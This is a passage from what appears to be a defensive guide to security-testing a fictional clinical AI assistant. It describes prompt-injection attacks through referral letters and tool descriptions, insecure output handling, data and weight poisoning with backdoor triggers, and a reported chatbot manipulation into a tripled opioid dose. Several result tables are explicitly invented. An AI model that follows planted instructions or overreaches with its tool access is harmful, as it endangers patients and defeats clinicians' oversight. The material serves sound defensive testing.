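Testers first need a complete list of the tools the model can call. They should take it from the code or from the requests that Juniper's server sends to the model, because the vendor's documentation may leave out some tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes three things to look for: functions the product doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and high-impact actions that nobody has to approve. One of its examples is a tool that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to remove.

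An invented list for Juniper has all three kinds of problem.

| Tool | Effect | Login it uses | Values the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search chart | Reads notes and letters | Clinician's | Search words |
| Read medication list | Reads current prescriptions | Clinician's | None |
| Save draft reply | Stores a draft for review | Clinician's | Text of the reply |
| Queue refill | Adds an entry for signature | Service account | Patient, drug, dose, quantity |
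| Cancel refill | Deletes an entry from the queue | Service account | Entry number |

The cancel tool is left over from a trial. Nobody uses it, and it deletes entries without confirmation, so the vendor should remove it. The refill tool is a bigger problem because its service account can write to any chart and the model selects the patient. OWASP advises running each tool with the permissions of the user who made the request, and having the system that the tool calls check whether the action is allowed.

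A safer design would also give the model fewer values to fill in. In the simulated record system of *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), every tool call needs a patient identifier, including calls to the three tools that write to the record. Juniper's server already tracks which chart the clinician has open, so the server can fill in the identifier instead of the model, and a planted letter then can't change it.

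Attackers may also be able to exploit the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated hospital in which an attacker altered one tool's description without changing the patient's record. The agent then ordered a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI, although a simpler examination had already found the patient's haemorrhoids. If Juniper gets any tools from another company's server, testers should find out who can edit the descriptions and whether the software detects changes to them.

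### Testing the refill queue

The test environment needs a stand-in for the order system. The server used in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) acknowledges each new order without saving it. This is safe, but testers can't see whether a repeated request creates two orders or whether the EHR would have rejected the dose. *PhysicianBench* (2026) runs each task on a separate, isolated record server, and its write tools return the record they have created. A disposable server like this suits Juniper better because testers can inspect the queue afterwards and then delete everything.

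The testers start by sending requests straight to the refill tool, without involving the model. The synthetic patient takes amlodipine 5 mg once a day. These results are invented.

| Request | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patient, drug and dose | Queued | Queued |
| Identifier of a patient the clinician can't open | Rejected | **Queued** |
| Amlodipine 20 mg | Rejected | **Queued** |
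| Drug that isn't on the medication list | Rejected | Rejected |
| Same request sent twice | One entry | **Two entries** |
| Negative quantity | Rejected | Rejected |
| Request from an expired session | Rejected | Rejected |

Three faults have appeared in seven requests. An attacker might need luck to make the model send the second request, but the tool would accept it every time.

The testers then try to trigger the tool from untrusted text. They scan 12 letters, each with a differently worded instruction to raise the dose, and ask Juniper to prepare the refill five times for each letter. They repeat the test after the vendor changes the tool to reject any dose that differs from the medication list.

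| Outcome in 60 runs | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests 20 mg | 18 | 17 |
| 20 mg reaches the queue | 18 | 0 |

The model is as easy to manipulate as before, but the attack no longer reaches the queue. The report should include both lines, because a tester who counted only the model's requests would think the fix had failed, and one who counted only queue entries might not realise that the same letter could still alter the summary. The count of zero queue entries is also stronger evidence than 60 clean runs of a model would be, because the testers can read the new rule in the code and confirm it with a direct request.

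The new rule can still fail when the patient is new to the clinic, as in Juniper's typical case. Her medication list may be empty, and the only source for her dose may be the referral letter, which is also what the attacker uses to get in. If the software copies the letter's dose into the medication list and then checks the refill against that list, the check will always pass. For a new patient, the clinic needs a second source, such as the pharmacy's dispensing record or a call to the previous practice. The testers should run the attack on a new patient as well as an established one.

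Testers should also repeat the test with a portal message and a saved note. They should watch every tool each time, since an instruction about a refill might lead the model to cancel an entry or save a misleading reply.

### Checking what the clinician approves

Approval protects the patient only if the clinician sees the order that the software will carry out. The approval screen should show the patient, drug, dose and quantity stored in the queue. If it shows the model's description instead, a planted letter could make the model queue a dangerous order and describe it in reassuring terms.

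To test this, someone edits the test copy so that the description reads "usual dose" while the stored order is for 20 mg. The testers then look at the approval screen on a workstation and on a phone, where a narrow column might cut off the dose. They also try to:

- change the order after the clinician has opened it but before she signs
- approve a batch of refills without opening any of them
- sign from an account that has no prescribing rights
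- find out from the screen where the dose came from

If the order changes, the software should discard the approval and request a new one. Clinicians can notice a wrong dose only if the screen shows it, though how often they notice it then is a separate question.

The software should also ignore claims of approval in the text the model reads. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials with five models and synthetic patients. The models could call a tool that returned patients' direct identifiers, though some tasks didn't require it. Under the three stricter privacy policies, three of the models called the tool unnecessarily in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply stated the task, and in 43% to 76% when the user claimed, without evidence, that the workflow already had approval.

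Lee and colleagues tested claims made by the user, not claims planted in documents. For Juniper, the testers can write in a portal message that the doctor has already agreed to the refill. The entry should still stay pending until it is signed, because approval should be a recorded action by a signed-in clinician, whatever the context window contains.

### Reconstructing an action from the log

A simple way to test the log is to give it to a member of the clinic's security staff who wasn't there for the test. The testers pick one bad refill and ask her to work out who made the request, which documents the model read, what values it sent, what the tool did with them, what the approval screen showed and who signed. If she can't trace the dose back to the referral letter, the clinic couldn't investigate a real attack either.

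The log has to include tool calls that leave no trace in the answer. Under the strictest policy Lee and colleagues tested, the three models still called the identifier tool unnecessarily in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In 48% to 93% of those calls, the markers planted in the records never appeared in the answer. Such access may not break HIPAA, whose "minimum necessary" rule exempts treatment, but a clinic can reasonably set a stricter rule for software.

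Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls in this study, but under one of the policies it skipped 15.4% of the calls it needed to make. Testers should count both kinds of error, since an assistant that doesn't look up a record it needs can also harm a patient.

Blocking unnecessary tool calls in code worked well. Lee and colleagues tested three checks that ran before the tool did, using calls proposed by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A simple rule based on the type of task stopped every unnecessary call and no necessary ones. This is a best-case result, because the rule used the same labels that defined which calls were necessary, but the rule is easy to copy. For example, summarising a patient's blood pressure doesn't require her address, so the server can withhold it from Juniper for that task.

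### When software trusts the model's text

Even if a model has no tools, a product can handle the model's output unsafely by passing it to a browser, database or another program without checking it first. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to functions they should not control, because whoever influences the prompt can influence the output.

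The table draws on the examples and fixes in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, with a harmless test for each.

| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Harmless test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The page runs the text as a script | Ask for a word in bold, using web page code, and see whether the page obeys the code | Convert the output to plain text, and restrict which scripts the page may run |
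| Database | The text changes a query | Ask about a synthetic patient called O'Brien and look for a database error | Parameterised queries |
| Server command or file name | The server runs a command or opens the wrong file | Read the code to see whether model text gets there | Let the model choose only from a fixed list |
| Email template | The clinic sends out an attacker's link | Ask for a link to a page the testers own | Remove links, or allow only the clinic's own |

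The O'Brien test works because an apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. An error suggests that the program is pasting the model's text into an SQL command. The program may be doing this even if no error appears, so the testers should still read the code.

Parameterised queries wouldn't be enough protection if Juniper let the model write whole queries, because the model could produce valid SQL that retrieves every patient's records. In that case, the database login would need to be read-only and limited to the open chart.

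### Quarkslab's chain of small faults

The security company Quarkslab describes how faults of this kind can combine. Its testers started with an ordinary account on a customer's production system and gained control of an administrator's account. To protect the customer, Quarkslab rebuilt the faults in a mock medical assistant with a chat screen and a patient database.

| Weakness | What it gave the attacker | Fix |
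|---|---|---|
| No effective limit on prompts | Many chances to find one that worked | Limits for each account |
| The chat displayed images from outside addresses | A way to send medical data to another server | Display no outside images |
| The browser ran script that the model had written | Control over the page | Convert model output to plain text, and restrict scripts |
| Scripts could read the session cookie, which keeps a user signed in | A copy of the user's login | Mark the cookie as unreadable by scripts |
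| Any signed-in user who had a conversation's address could open it | A way to reach other people's browsers | Check on the server who may open each conversation |

The script ran only in the attacker's own conversation, where it could do little harm. But because the ownership check was missing, other users could open that conversation if the attacker sent them its address. When an administrator opened it, the script sent the administrator's session cookie to the attacker, who could then use the whole platform as that administrator.

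Quarkslab considers safe handling of the model's output the most important fix, and the limits of the other fixes support this view. An ownership check would stop one patient from opening another's conversation, but an administrator who reviews flagged conversations would still be allowed to open the one containing the attack. Protecting the cookie would stop the attacker from copying it, but a script on the page could still send requests while the administrator was signed in. Safe output handling avoids both problems because the browser never runs the model's text.

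A clinic that rated these faults separately might well have called most of them minor. OWASP's ranking could also mislead the clinic, because improper output handling has fallen from fifth place to last, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Juniper's testers should try to combine their findings before rating any of them.

Quarkslab doesn't name the customer or its industry. It also had to use a different model in the mock assistant because the original was no longer available. The case is good evidence that such a chain can work in a live product, but it doesn't show how many medical assistants have the same faults. Quarkslab sells security audits, as its article mentions at the end.

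### Ordinary faults in a medical chat app

Some serious faults don't involve the model's output. Payatu's *The Hidden Risks of AI in MedTech And How to Fix Them* describes an assessment of an iPhone app in which patients chat with an LLM. The testers got the model to ignore its medical safety limits. They also found that session tokens, the data that proves a user has signed in, still worked after the user had logged out. Anyone who had copied a token could keep reading the patient's chats.

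The app also stored chat histories unencrypted on the phone and left them visible when someone returned to the app. Any tester of mobile apps would look for these faults, but a team that tested only prompts would miss them. Juniper's testers can check for the logout fault in a few minutes by recording a request while signed in, logging out and sending the request again. The server should reject it. This is especially important on a ward, where several people use one computer.

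Payatu probably overstates one finding. It warns that attackers on the same network could intercept medical conversations because the app didn't use certificate pinning, which makes an app accept only specific security certificates. Without pinning, normal encryption still protects the traffic unless the attacker can get the phone to trust a false certificate. The lack of pinning is worth reporting, but as a much less serious problem than the tokens.

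Payatu sells security testing, and its undated article doesn't name the client or include the original report. Much of the article tells the story of an invented patient. The article is weak evidence of how common these faults are, but it is a good reason to run an ordinary penetration test.

### What a safer design changed

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, used a working application that writes medical reports to measure how much the software around a model can limit an attack. In the original design, one agent had access to every tool, and the software built prompts from data that a user could alter before it reached the server. The redesign built prompts on the server, split the work between several agents, limited each to a list of permitted tools, and screened requests for known attack wordings.

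The tests ran both designs on synthetic patients in May and June 2026, using five small, cheap models. They included 800 reports written without attacks and 500 attacks. Attacks hidden in retrieved records succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the new one. For attacks in the chart's free-text fields, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. The results differ much more when grouped by the attacker's goal.

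| Attacker's goal | Attacks on each design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through chart text | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The redesign stopped seven of the tool attacks. In six of them, the model still tried to make the forbidden call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. Such a list could not prevent the model from writing a false diagnosis, because the task required it to write diagnoses. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result.

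Kearns suggests adding values from trusted software to the report after the model has finished, so that planted text can't alter them. The study didn't test this idea, but it suits Juniper well. If the server copies the dose from an established patient's medication list, the model only has to identify which prescription to refill.

The redesign also raised the reports' accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5%, though a regular report took about 7 to 22 seconds longer. The original design was unusually easy to attack because users could alter its prompts, so a vendor that already builds prompts on its server would probably see a smaller security gain. Each attack ran only once per model, and one person scored them all, knowing which design was which. Kearns works for a partner of the company whose platform hosted the application but received no funding from either.

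A more serious limitation is that the attacker didn't adapt to the new defences. The screening software rejected only two of the 20 attacks on chart text, both of them crude commands to override instructions. Two others that read like physicians' notes succeeded against every model in both designs. An attacker who studied the redesign would probably write more attacks like these.

Gaps in the logs also limit what vendors can learn from the study. Of the 43 attacks that worked only against the original design, Kearns could tell that the list of permitted tools stopped six and the screening stopped at most six. One of the other controls hadn't logged its decisions, so nobody can say what stopped the remaining 31.

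### Whether several agents can catch a planted instruction

A vendor might address false diagnoses by having several models discuss each case. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two research systems that work this way, MDAgents and MedAgents. In their main test, they used 591 medical exam questions as patient records and planted one passage at the end of each. They tried eight kinds of passage and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to a particular wrong one.

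| System | No defence | Best existing defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents helped a little with Qwen and made results worse with Llama. Every agent reads the same planted passage, so they tend to make the same mistake. In MDAgents teams using Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of records without an attack and for almost two-thirds with one.

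The new defence separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the system's answer, a model checks the judgements against the findings alone. The software removes any that fail, and the system decides again. The idea came from an odd result. After the system had followed a planted passage, the same model rejected that passage 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it separately.

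Sakib and colleagues also used 100 questions and Qwen to test attackers who adapted. Attacks designed to get round one step of the defence succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A buyer who saw only the 4% to 7% from the fixed attacks would badly underestimate a persistent attacker. A patient using a chatbot can adapt in this way because he sees every answer, but someone who posts a letter to Juniper's clinic usually can't, unless he practises on a similar product first.

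The defence can also remove good advice. On the hardest questions, MDAgents with Qwen scored 37% without help and 83% when the record included a true note pointing to the right answer. With the defence on, the score with the note fell to 52% because the checking model rejected advice it couldn't confirm. In a clinic, the defence could discard a specialist's opinion on a rare disease. A false finding, such as a letter stating that the patient already takes 20 mg, would also get through because the defence assumes findings are true.

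None of these systems could order anything, and exam questions are much shorter than real charts. For Juniper, this kind of check could make a false summary less likely, but the refill tool would still need its own limits.

### Cost and availability

An attacker can also make an assistant slow, expensive or unavailable. The simplest method is to send it too much text, such as a 400-page referral or hundreds of portal messages. Testers should check whether Juniper rejects the text, processes all of it or silently drops part of the chart to make room. Dropping part of the chart is the most dangerous outcome, because the clinician may get a normal-looking summary with the allergy list missing.

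Loops can cost more than long documents. ReversingLabs quotes a warning that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. An agent may keep calling a tool that returns an error, or a planted instruction may tell it to keep searching. Each call usually sends the model everything from the earlier calls again, so the total grows faster than the number of calls:

total tokens = *n* × *B* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

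Here *n* is the number of calls, *B* is the number of tokens in the first call and *k* is the number of tokens each later call adds. If the first call has 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 1,000, five calls process 60,000 tokens in total. A loop of 200 calls processes 21.9 million, or 365 times as many.

The usual controls are limits on steps, tool calls, time and spending. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* also lists blocking runaway agents. The testers can make a tool in the test environment return errors and see when Juniper stops, but they should agree a spending cap with the vendor first. They also need to check whose allowance the attack uses up. If the whole clinic shares one limit, one patient could shut Juniper down for everybody by sending hundreds of long messages.

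Finally, the clinic should practise working without Juniper. The testers switch it off in the test environment while a nurse and a doctor handle a few synthetic patients. The nurse and doctor should still be able to open the charts, read the referral letters and enter refills by hand. After switching Juniper back on, the testers look for duplicate refills, because it may retry ones that the staff have already entered.

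## Testing for tampered data and models

An attacker can corrupt Juniper's answers by altering the model's original training data, the examples a company uses to fine-tune it, or the reference collection that the software searches. A clinic can run its own test of the reference collection by planting a false guideline in a test copy and counting the answers that repeat it. Tampering with the model is much harder to detect, because no page in the collection contains the false information and the model may answer everything else correctly. A clinic therefore also needs records of where the model and its data came from.

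These tests look for false information, such as a wrong dose stated as fact, rather than planted instructions. A filter for suspicious instructions would miss a sentence whose only fault is a wrong dose.

| Point of tampering | Who could do it | Who it could affect | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can publish text that the model provider collects | Users of every product built on the model | Mainly the model provider |
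| Fine-tuning | Anyone who supplies the examples or distributes an altered model | Every customer with that version | The vendor, and partly the clinic |
| Reference collection | Anyone who can edit it or a source it copies | Everyone whose question retrieves the page | The clinic |

According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. A clinic with a small budget should test for injection first.

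### Who can change the reference collection

The testers start by listing everyone who can add, change or delete a page. Besides the official editors, the list may include an administrator of the shared drive and the vendor's support staff. Some collections copy guidelines from outside websites overnight, so a change to one of those sites could reach Juniper without anyone at the clinic editing anything.

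The testers then try to add a harmless page from each type of account and check whether it reaches the search index. They also check whether a second person must approve each change, and whether the edit history keeps the editor's name and the old text. Without that history, the clinic might find a false dose but not know how long it had been there.

### A worked test with a false guideline

Models often treat false statements in their input as true. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health that analysed more than a million prompts across nine leading models. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. Although these claims were in notes rather than a reference collection, retrieved pages enter the context window in the same way, so testers should expect Juniper to follow some false guidelines.

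Suppose the clinic's guide tells staff to check a patient's potassium two weeks after the patient starts lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium levels. In a test copy, the testers write a page in the same style that gives the interval as 17 weeks. They use 17 as a marker because a normal answer would be very unlikely to contain it. An invented drug would be an even clearer marker, but the test would probably exaggerate the danger because the model would have learned nothing that contradicted the page.

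The testers write 40 differently worded questions about monitoring and ask each one once on three versions of the collection. These results are invented.

| Outcome | Original collection | False page added beside the true one | False page replaces the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| False page retrieved | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| Answer gives 17 weeks without a warning | 0 | 12 | 33 |
| Answer points out a conflict | 0 | 10 | 1 |
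| Answer gives two weeks | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| No interval given | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Juniper adopted the false guideline in 30% of answers when the true page was still there and in 82.5% when the true page was gone. The 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 45% and 68% to 91%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Permission to overwrite or delete a page is therefore more dangerous than permission to add one, and the clinic could let fewer people overwrite or delete pages.

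The vendor could also have the software warn the clinician whenever two retrieved pages give different values, as ten of the answers did, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. Citations offer limited protection, because a clinician who clicks on the source for "17 weeks" will find a page with that figure. The screen should therefore also show who last changed the page and when.

Finally, the testers restore the original page and ask the 40 questions again. If a few answers still give 17 weeks, the search index or a stored copy may be out of date. The clinic needs to know how long a correction takes to reach clinicians, because in a real attack the false guideline would keep causing harm until then.

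The same design works for a referral letter that states a wrong dose as fact. Testers put the letter in a synthetic chart and count how many summaries repeat the wrong dose, with and without a correct medication list in the same chart.

### What poisoned fine-tuning did to medical models

Fine-tuning can put false advice into the model itself. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested this with 1,200 real, de-identified discharge notes from a US hospital. They wrote prompts to make models discourage Covid-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous drug combination and order unnecessary scans, then used 1,000 notes with the resulting harmful answers as training examples. They kept the other 200 notes for testing and fine-tuned separate copies of each model on good answers for comparison.

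| Model | Recommends vaccine: clean / poisoned | Recommends dangerous drugs: clean / poisoned | Recommends ultrasound: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

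The copies fine-tuned on good answers are essential for comparison, because harmless fine-tuning also changed the models a great deal. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8% of patients before fine-tuning and for 87% after fine-tuning on clean examples. Without them, a tester who saw a large change after an update could easily mistake ordinary training for an attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three standard medical question sets. Their conclusion that the scores were at the same level is broadly right, but two of the nine comparisons show a clear drop. The version poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% on one set, against 73.6% for the clean version, and the version poisoned to recommend dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. Both gaps are at least three times their standard error. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 61.2%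 would have no reason to suspect that the model recommended a dangerous drug combination to most patients.

Other ways of detecting the poisoning had serious limits. Poisoned versions of Llama-3.3 tended to have larger changes in their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but a tester needs a clean version to judge whether the changes are unusually large. Rewording the prompts cut the average attack success rate by about 43% for poisoned GPT-4o and 17% for poisoned Llama-3.3. When Yang and colleagues included reworded prompts in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3. They also asked GPT-4 to tell malicious answers from clean ones, and it was right less than 1% of the time. Random guessing would be right far more often on an even mix of the two, so that figure may count only the malicious answers.

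The attack needed many poisoned examples. Harmful recommendations rose with the poisoned share of the training set, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. A dishonest supplier who controlled the whole dataset could achieve the results in the table, but an outsider who slipped a few bad examples into a vendor's dataset would probably achieve much less.

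Such a supplier could also publish the finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, put a poisoned model on a public model-sharing site as a demonstration. A vendor that builds on a downloaded medical model should therefore find out who fine-tuned it.

### Medical falsehoods in the original training data

A general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of public text, so an attacker may not need access to any company's systems to tamper with it. The best-known medical study of this risk is by Alber, Yang and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025). They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US government patient-safety summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Their hospital, NYU Langone,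 says that the dataset was the Pile and that an AI model wrote the misinformation.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training text raised harmful completions by 4.8%. The importance of this modest rise depends on how often the clean model gave harmful answers and on what counted as harm, so a vendor that repeats the test should report both. Ideally, clinicians would judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

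The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, probably because benchmarks cover medicine broadly, while an attacker can target a few subjects. If five questions in a 1,000-question exam concern the poisoned subject, getting all five wrong lowers the score by at most half a percentage point. That drop would be hard to notice, because the standard error on one of the exams that Yang and colleagues used was about one point.

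Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between things such as drugs and diseases. Artsi and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall) and that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful (its precision). They give an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, as 85.7%. Their recall and precision figures give an F1 score of 86.3%, so one of the three reported figures is probably slightly off.

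Harmful answers are rare in normal use, so most of the check's warnings would be false alarms, as with an LLM grader. Assuming half the passages in the trial were harmful, about 4% of the warnings would be correct at a clinic where 1% of answers are harmful. The check is more useful before release, when a vendor can have pharmacists review everything it flags on high-risk subjects.

The graph also has to be trustworthy. Developers build such graphs from published research, so Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use an LLM to poison them (*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*). A vendor that relies on this check should control which publications can change the graph.

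### How few documents can plant a trigger

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much text an attacker needs to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

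The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were no better protected, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make very large models impractical to poison.

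The result is worrying, but it doesn't show that 250 false articles could make a model say a dangerous dose is safe. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in normal training text, so nothing there contradicts the gibberish. A false dose, however, competes with every correct statement of that dose in textbooks and articles. The fine-tuning results of Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Clean and poisoned examples in their mixed datasets gave opposite answers to the same questions, and the share of poisoned examples had a large effect.

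Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and this effect slowly weakened as the model kept training on clean text. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

The researchers did find a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. So a vendor can't assume that a large dataset will dilute a few poisoned examples.

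### Comparing answers before and after an update

A clinic that can't inspect the training data can still look for sudden changes in the model's recommendations. Testers write a fixed set of questions on subjects where a wrong answer would be dangerous, such as maximum doses and drug interactions, and a pharmacist confirms the correct answers. The testers then run the set on the old and new versions of the model, with the same system prompt and reference collection, and compare the answers question by question.

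Suppose the set has 200 questions, 20 on each of ten subjects. The old version answers 188 correctly and the new one 186. The totals differ by only two, but eight answers have gone from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If five of the eight new errors concern blood thinners, the clinic should investigate before installing the update, because randomly distributed errors would put five or more in the same subject less than 1% of the time.

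The testers should first repeat the questions whose answers changed several times on both versions, because some differences will be ordinary variation. If the errors persist, the most likely cause is still a flaw in the vendor's training. The clinic should reject the update either way, since a wrong blood thinner dose is just as dangerous when it is accidental.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends validating AI products in a staging environment and again after updates, and having a procedure for rolling back to an earlier model. Rolling back helps only if the clinic or vendor knows the earlier model is sound, so they should keep that model's test results with it.

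### Verifying signatures and versions

An attacker can also alter a finished model without more training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could plant false medical facts without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. The study confirmed this with 1,025 false facts.

A cryptographic hash can reveal this kind of change. It is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. If the vendor hosts its own model, the testers can ask it to:

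1. calculate the hash of the model that is running now
2. compare it with the hash in the signed release record
3. try to load a slightly altered copy in the test environment and confirm that the software refuses it

If Juniper uses a model on a provider's cloud, usually neither the clinic nor the vendor can calculate the model's hash. But they can check that requests name a dated version rather than a label such as "latest", which may later point to a different model. The server log should record the version used for each answer.

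A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the issuer signed it. If the training data already contained poisoned examples, the signature will still be valid.

### Why good answers can't rule out a hidden trigger

The update comparison can find a falsehood that affects every question about blood thinners, but it will probably miss one that appears only after a phrase known to the attacker. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 8 trillion possible sequences. A million test questions with 500 different sequences each would cover at most 500 million of them, or one in 16,000.

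Testers also can't narrow the search for a trigger by trying similar phrases, which rarely set it off in experiments by Souly and colleagues. More test runs without a failure don't rule out a trigger either, because it might work every time on a question that no tester would think to ask.

Some triggers are easier to find. An attacker who wants to affect many patients might choose a common drug name as the trigger, and ordinary questions about that drug would then reveal the tampering. Behavioural tests are therefore worth running, but the report should describe a clean result as "no change found on these subjects", not as proof that nobody has tampered with the model.

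### Provenance records and the AI bill of materials

Provenance records show where a model and its data came from, who handled them and what changed. A vendor can use them to reject data from unknown sources, but they are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find false articles in a public dataset, a clinic with good records can check the same day whether its model was trained on that dataset, instead of waiting for each supplier to investigate. The records can't prove that the data is clean, since an accurate record may list a poisoned dataset.

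An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) collects this information in a list of a product's models, data and other components. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) proposed AIBOMs, along with a version called the Trusted AI BOM, to make the supply chain for AI-enabled medical devices easier to see and trace. The previews' separate guidance on incident response calls for secure, verifiable backups of models.

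The previews are short summaries and don't specify what an AIBOM must contain. For Juniper, a useful one might look like this.

| Component | What to record | How the clinic could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Provider, dated version, hash if available | Compare with the version in the server log |
| Fine-tuning data | Source, dates, who could edit it | Ask for the approval record of one batch |
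| Reference collection | Owner, version, outside sources | Compare with the edit history |
| Search and text-recognition software | Supplier and version | Compare with the installed copy |

The last column is important because a vendor could fill in the list once and never update it. One wrong version number would be reason enough to doubt the other entries.

Since the previews, the Health Sector Coordinating Council has produced longer guidance on AI governance, with sections on the AIBOM and the risks of open-source models. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of a similar list, according to SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials* (2026). A clinic can use these documents to decide what its contract should require.

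### AAMI's guidance for machine-learning devices

Medical device makers can also consult *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. The 26-page report covers threats that can arise in data collection, product design, deployment, use and maintenance. AAMI says its AI committee chose this format over a longer technical document because the issue was urgent.

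The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026. Arnett (2026) describes it as a clearer reference point for manufacturers and another document that hospitals can ask about when they buy. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that FDA questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning, have increased dramatically since the agency recognised CR515 and issued its draft AI guidance. The firm advises manufacturers on applications for these devices, so it sees many of the questions but also has an interest in stressing them.

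CR515 was written for devices, and a product like Juniper may not be one, but the vendor could still use the five stages as a checklist. A buyer can ask what the vendor did at each stage to prevent tampering and request the evidence for one stage, such as the record of who approved the last change to the fine-tuning data.

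## Rating, fixing and retesting what was found

A security finding about an AI assistant often begins with alarming output, but its severity depends mostly on where that output can go next. A dispute in early 2026 between a testing firm and a telehealth company shows how hard this can be for outsiders to determine.

### The dispute over Doctronic's chatbot

Doctronic runs a public medical chatbot and, in a pilot approved by Utah, an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. In January 2026, the British security firm Mindgard gave the public chatbot false regulatory updates, which it accepted as genuine. The chatbot then stated the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 mg every 12 hours, triple the usual level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* adds that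 the chatbot wrote the tripled dose into the kind of clinical note that goes to a doctor.

The note is the strongest part of Mindgard's case. A doctor who receives it can prescribe, and may assume that the dose came from the patient's history. Mindgard also blames a weakness common to LLMs, so the model in the Utah pilot probably has it too.

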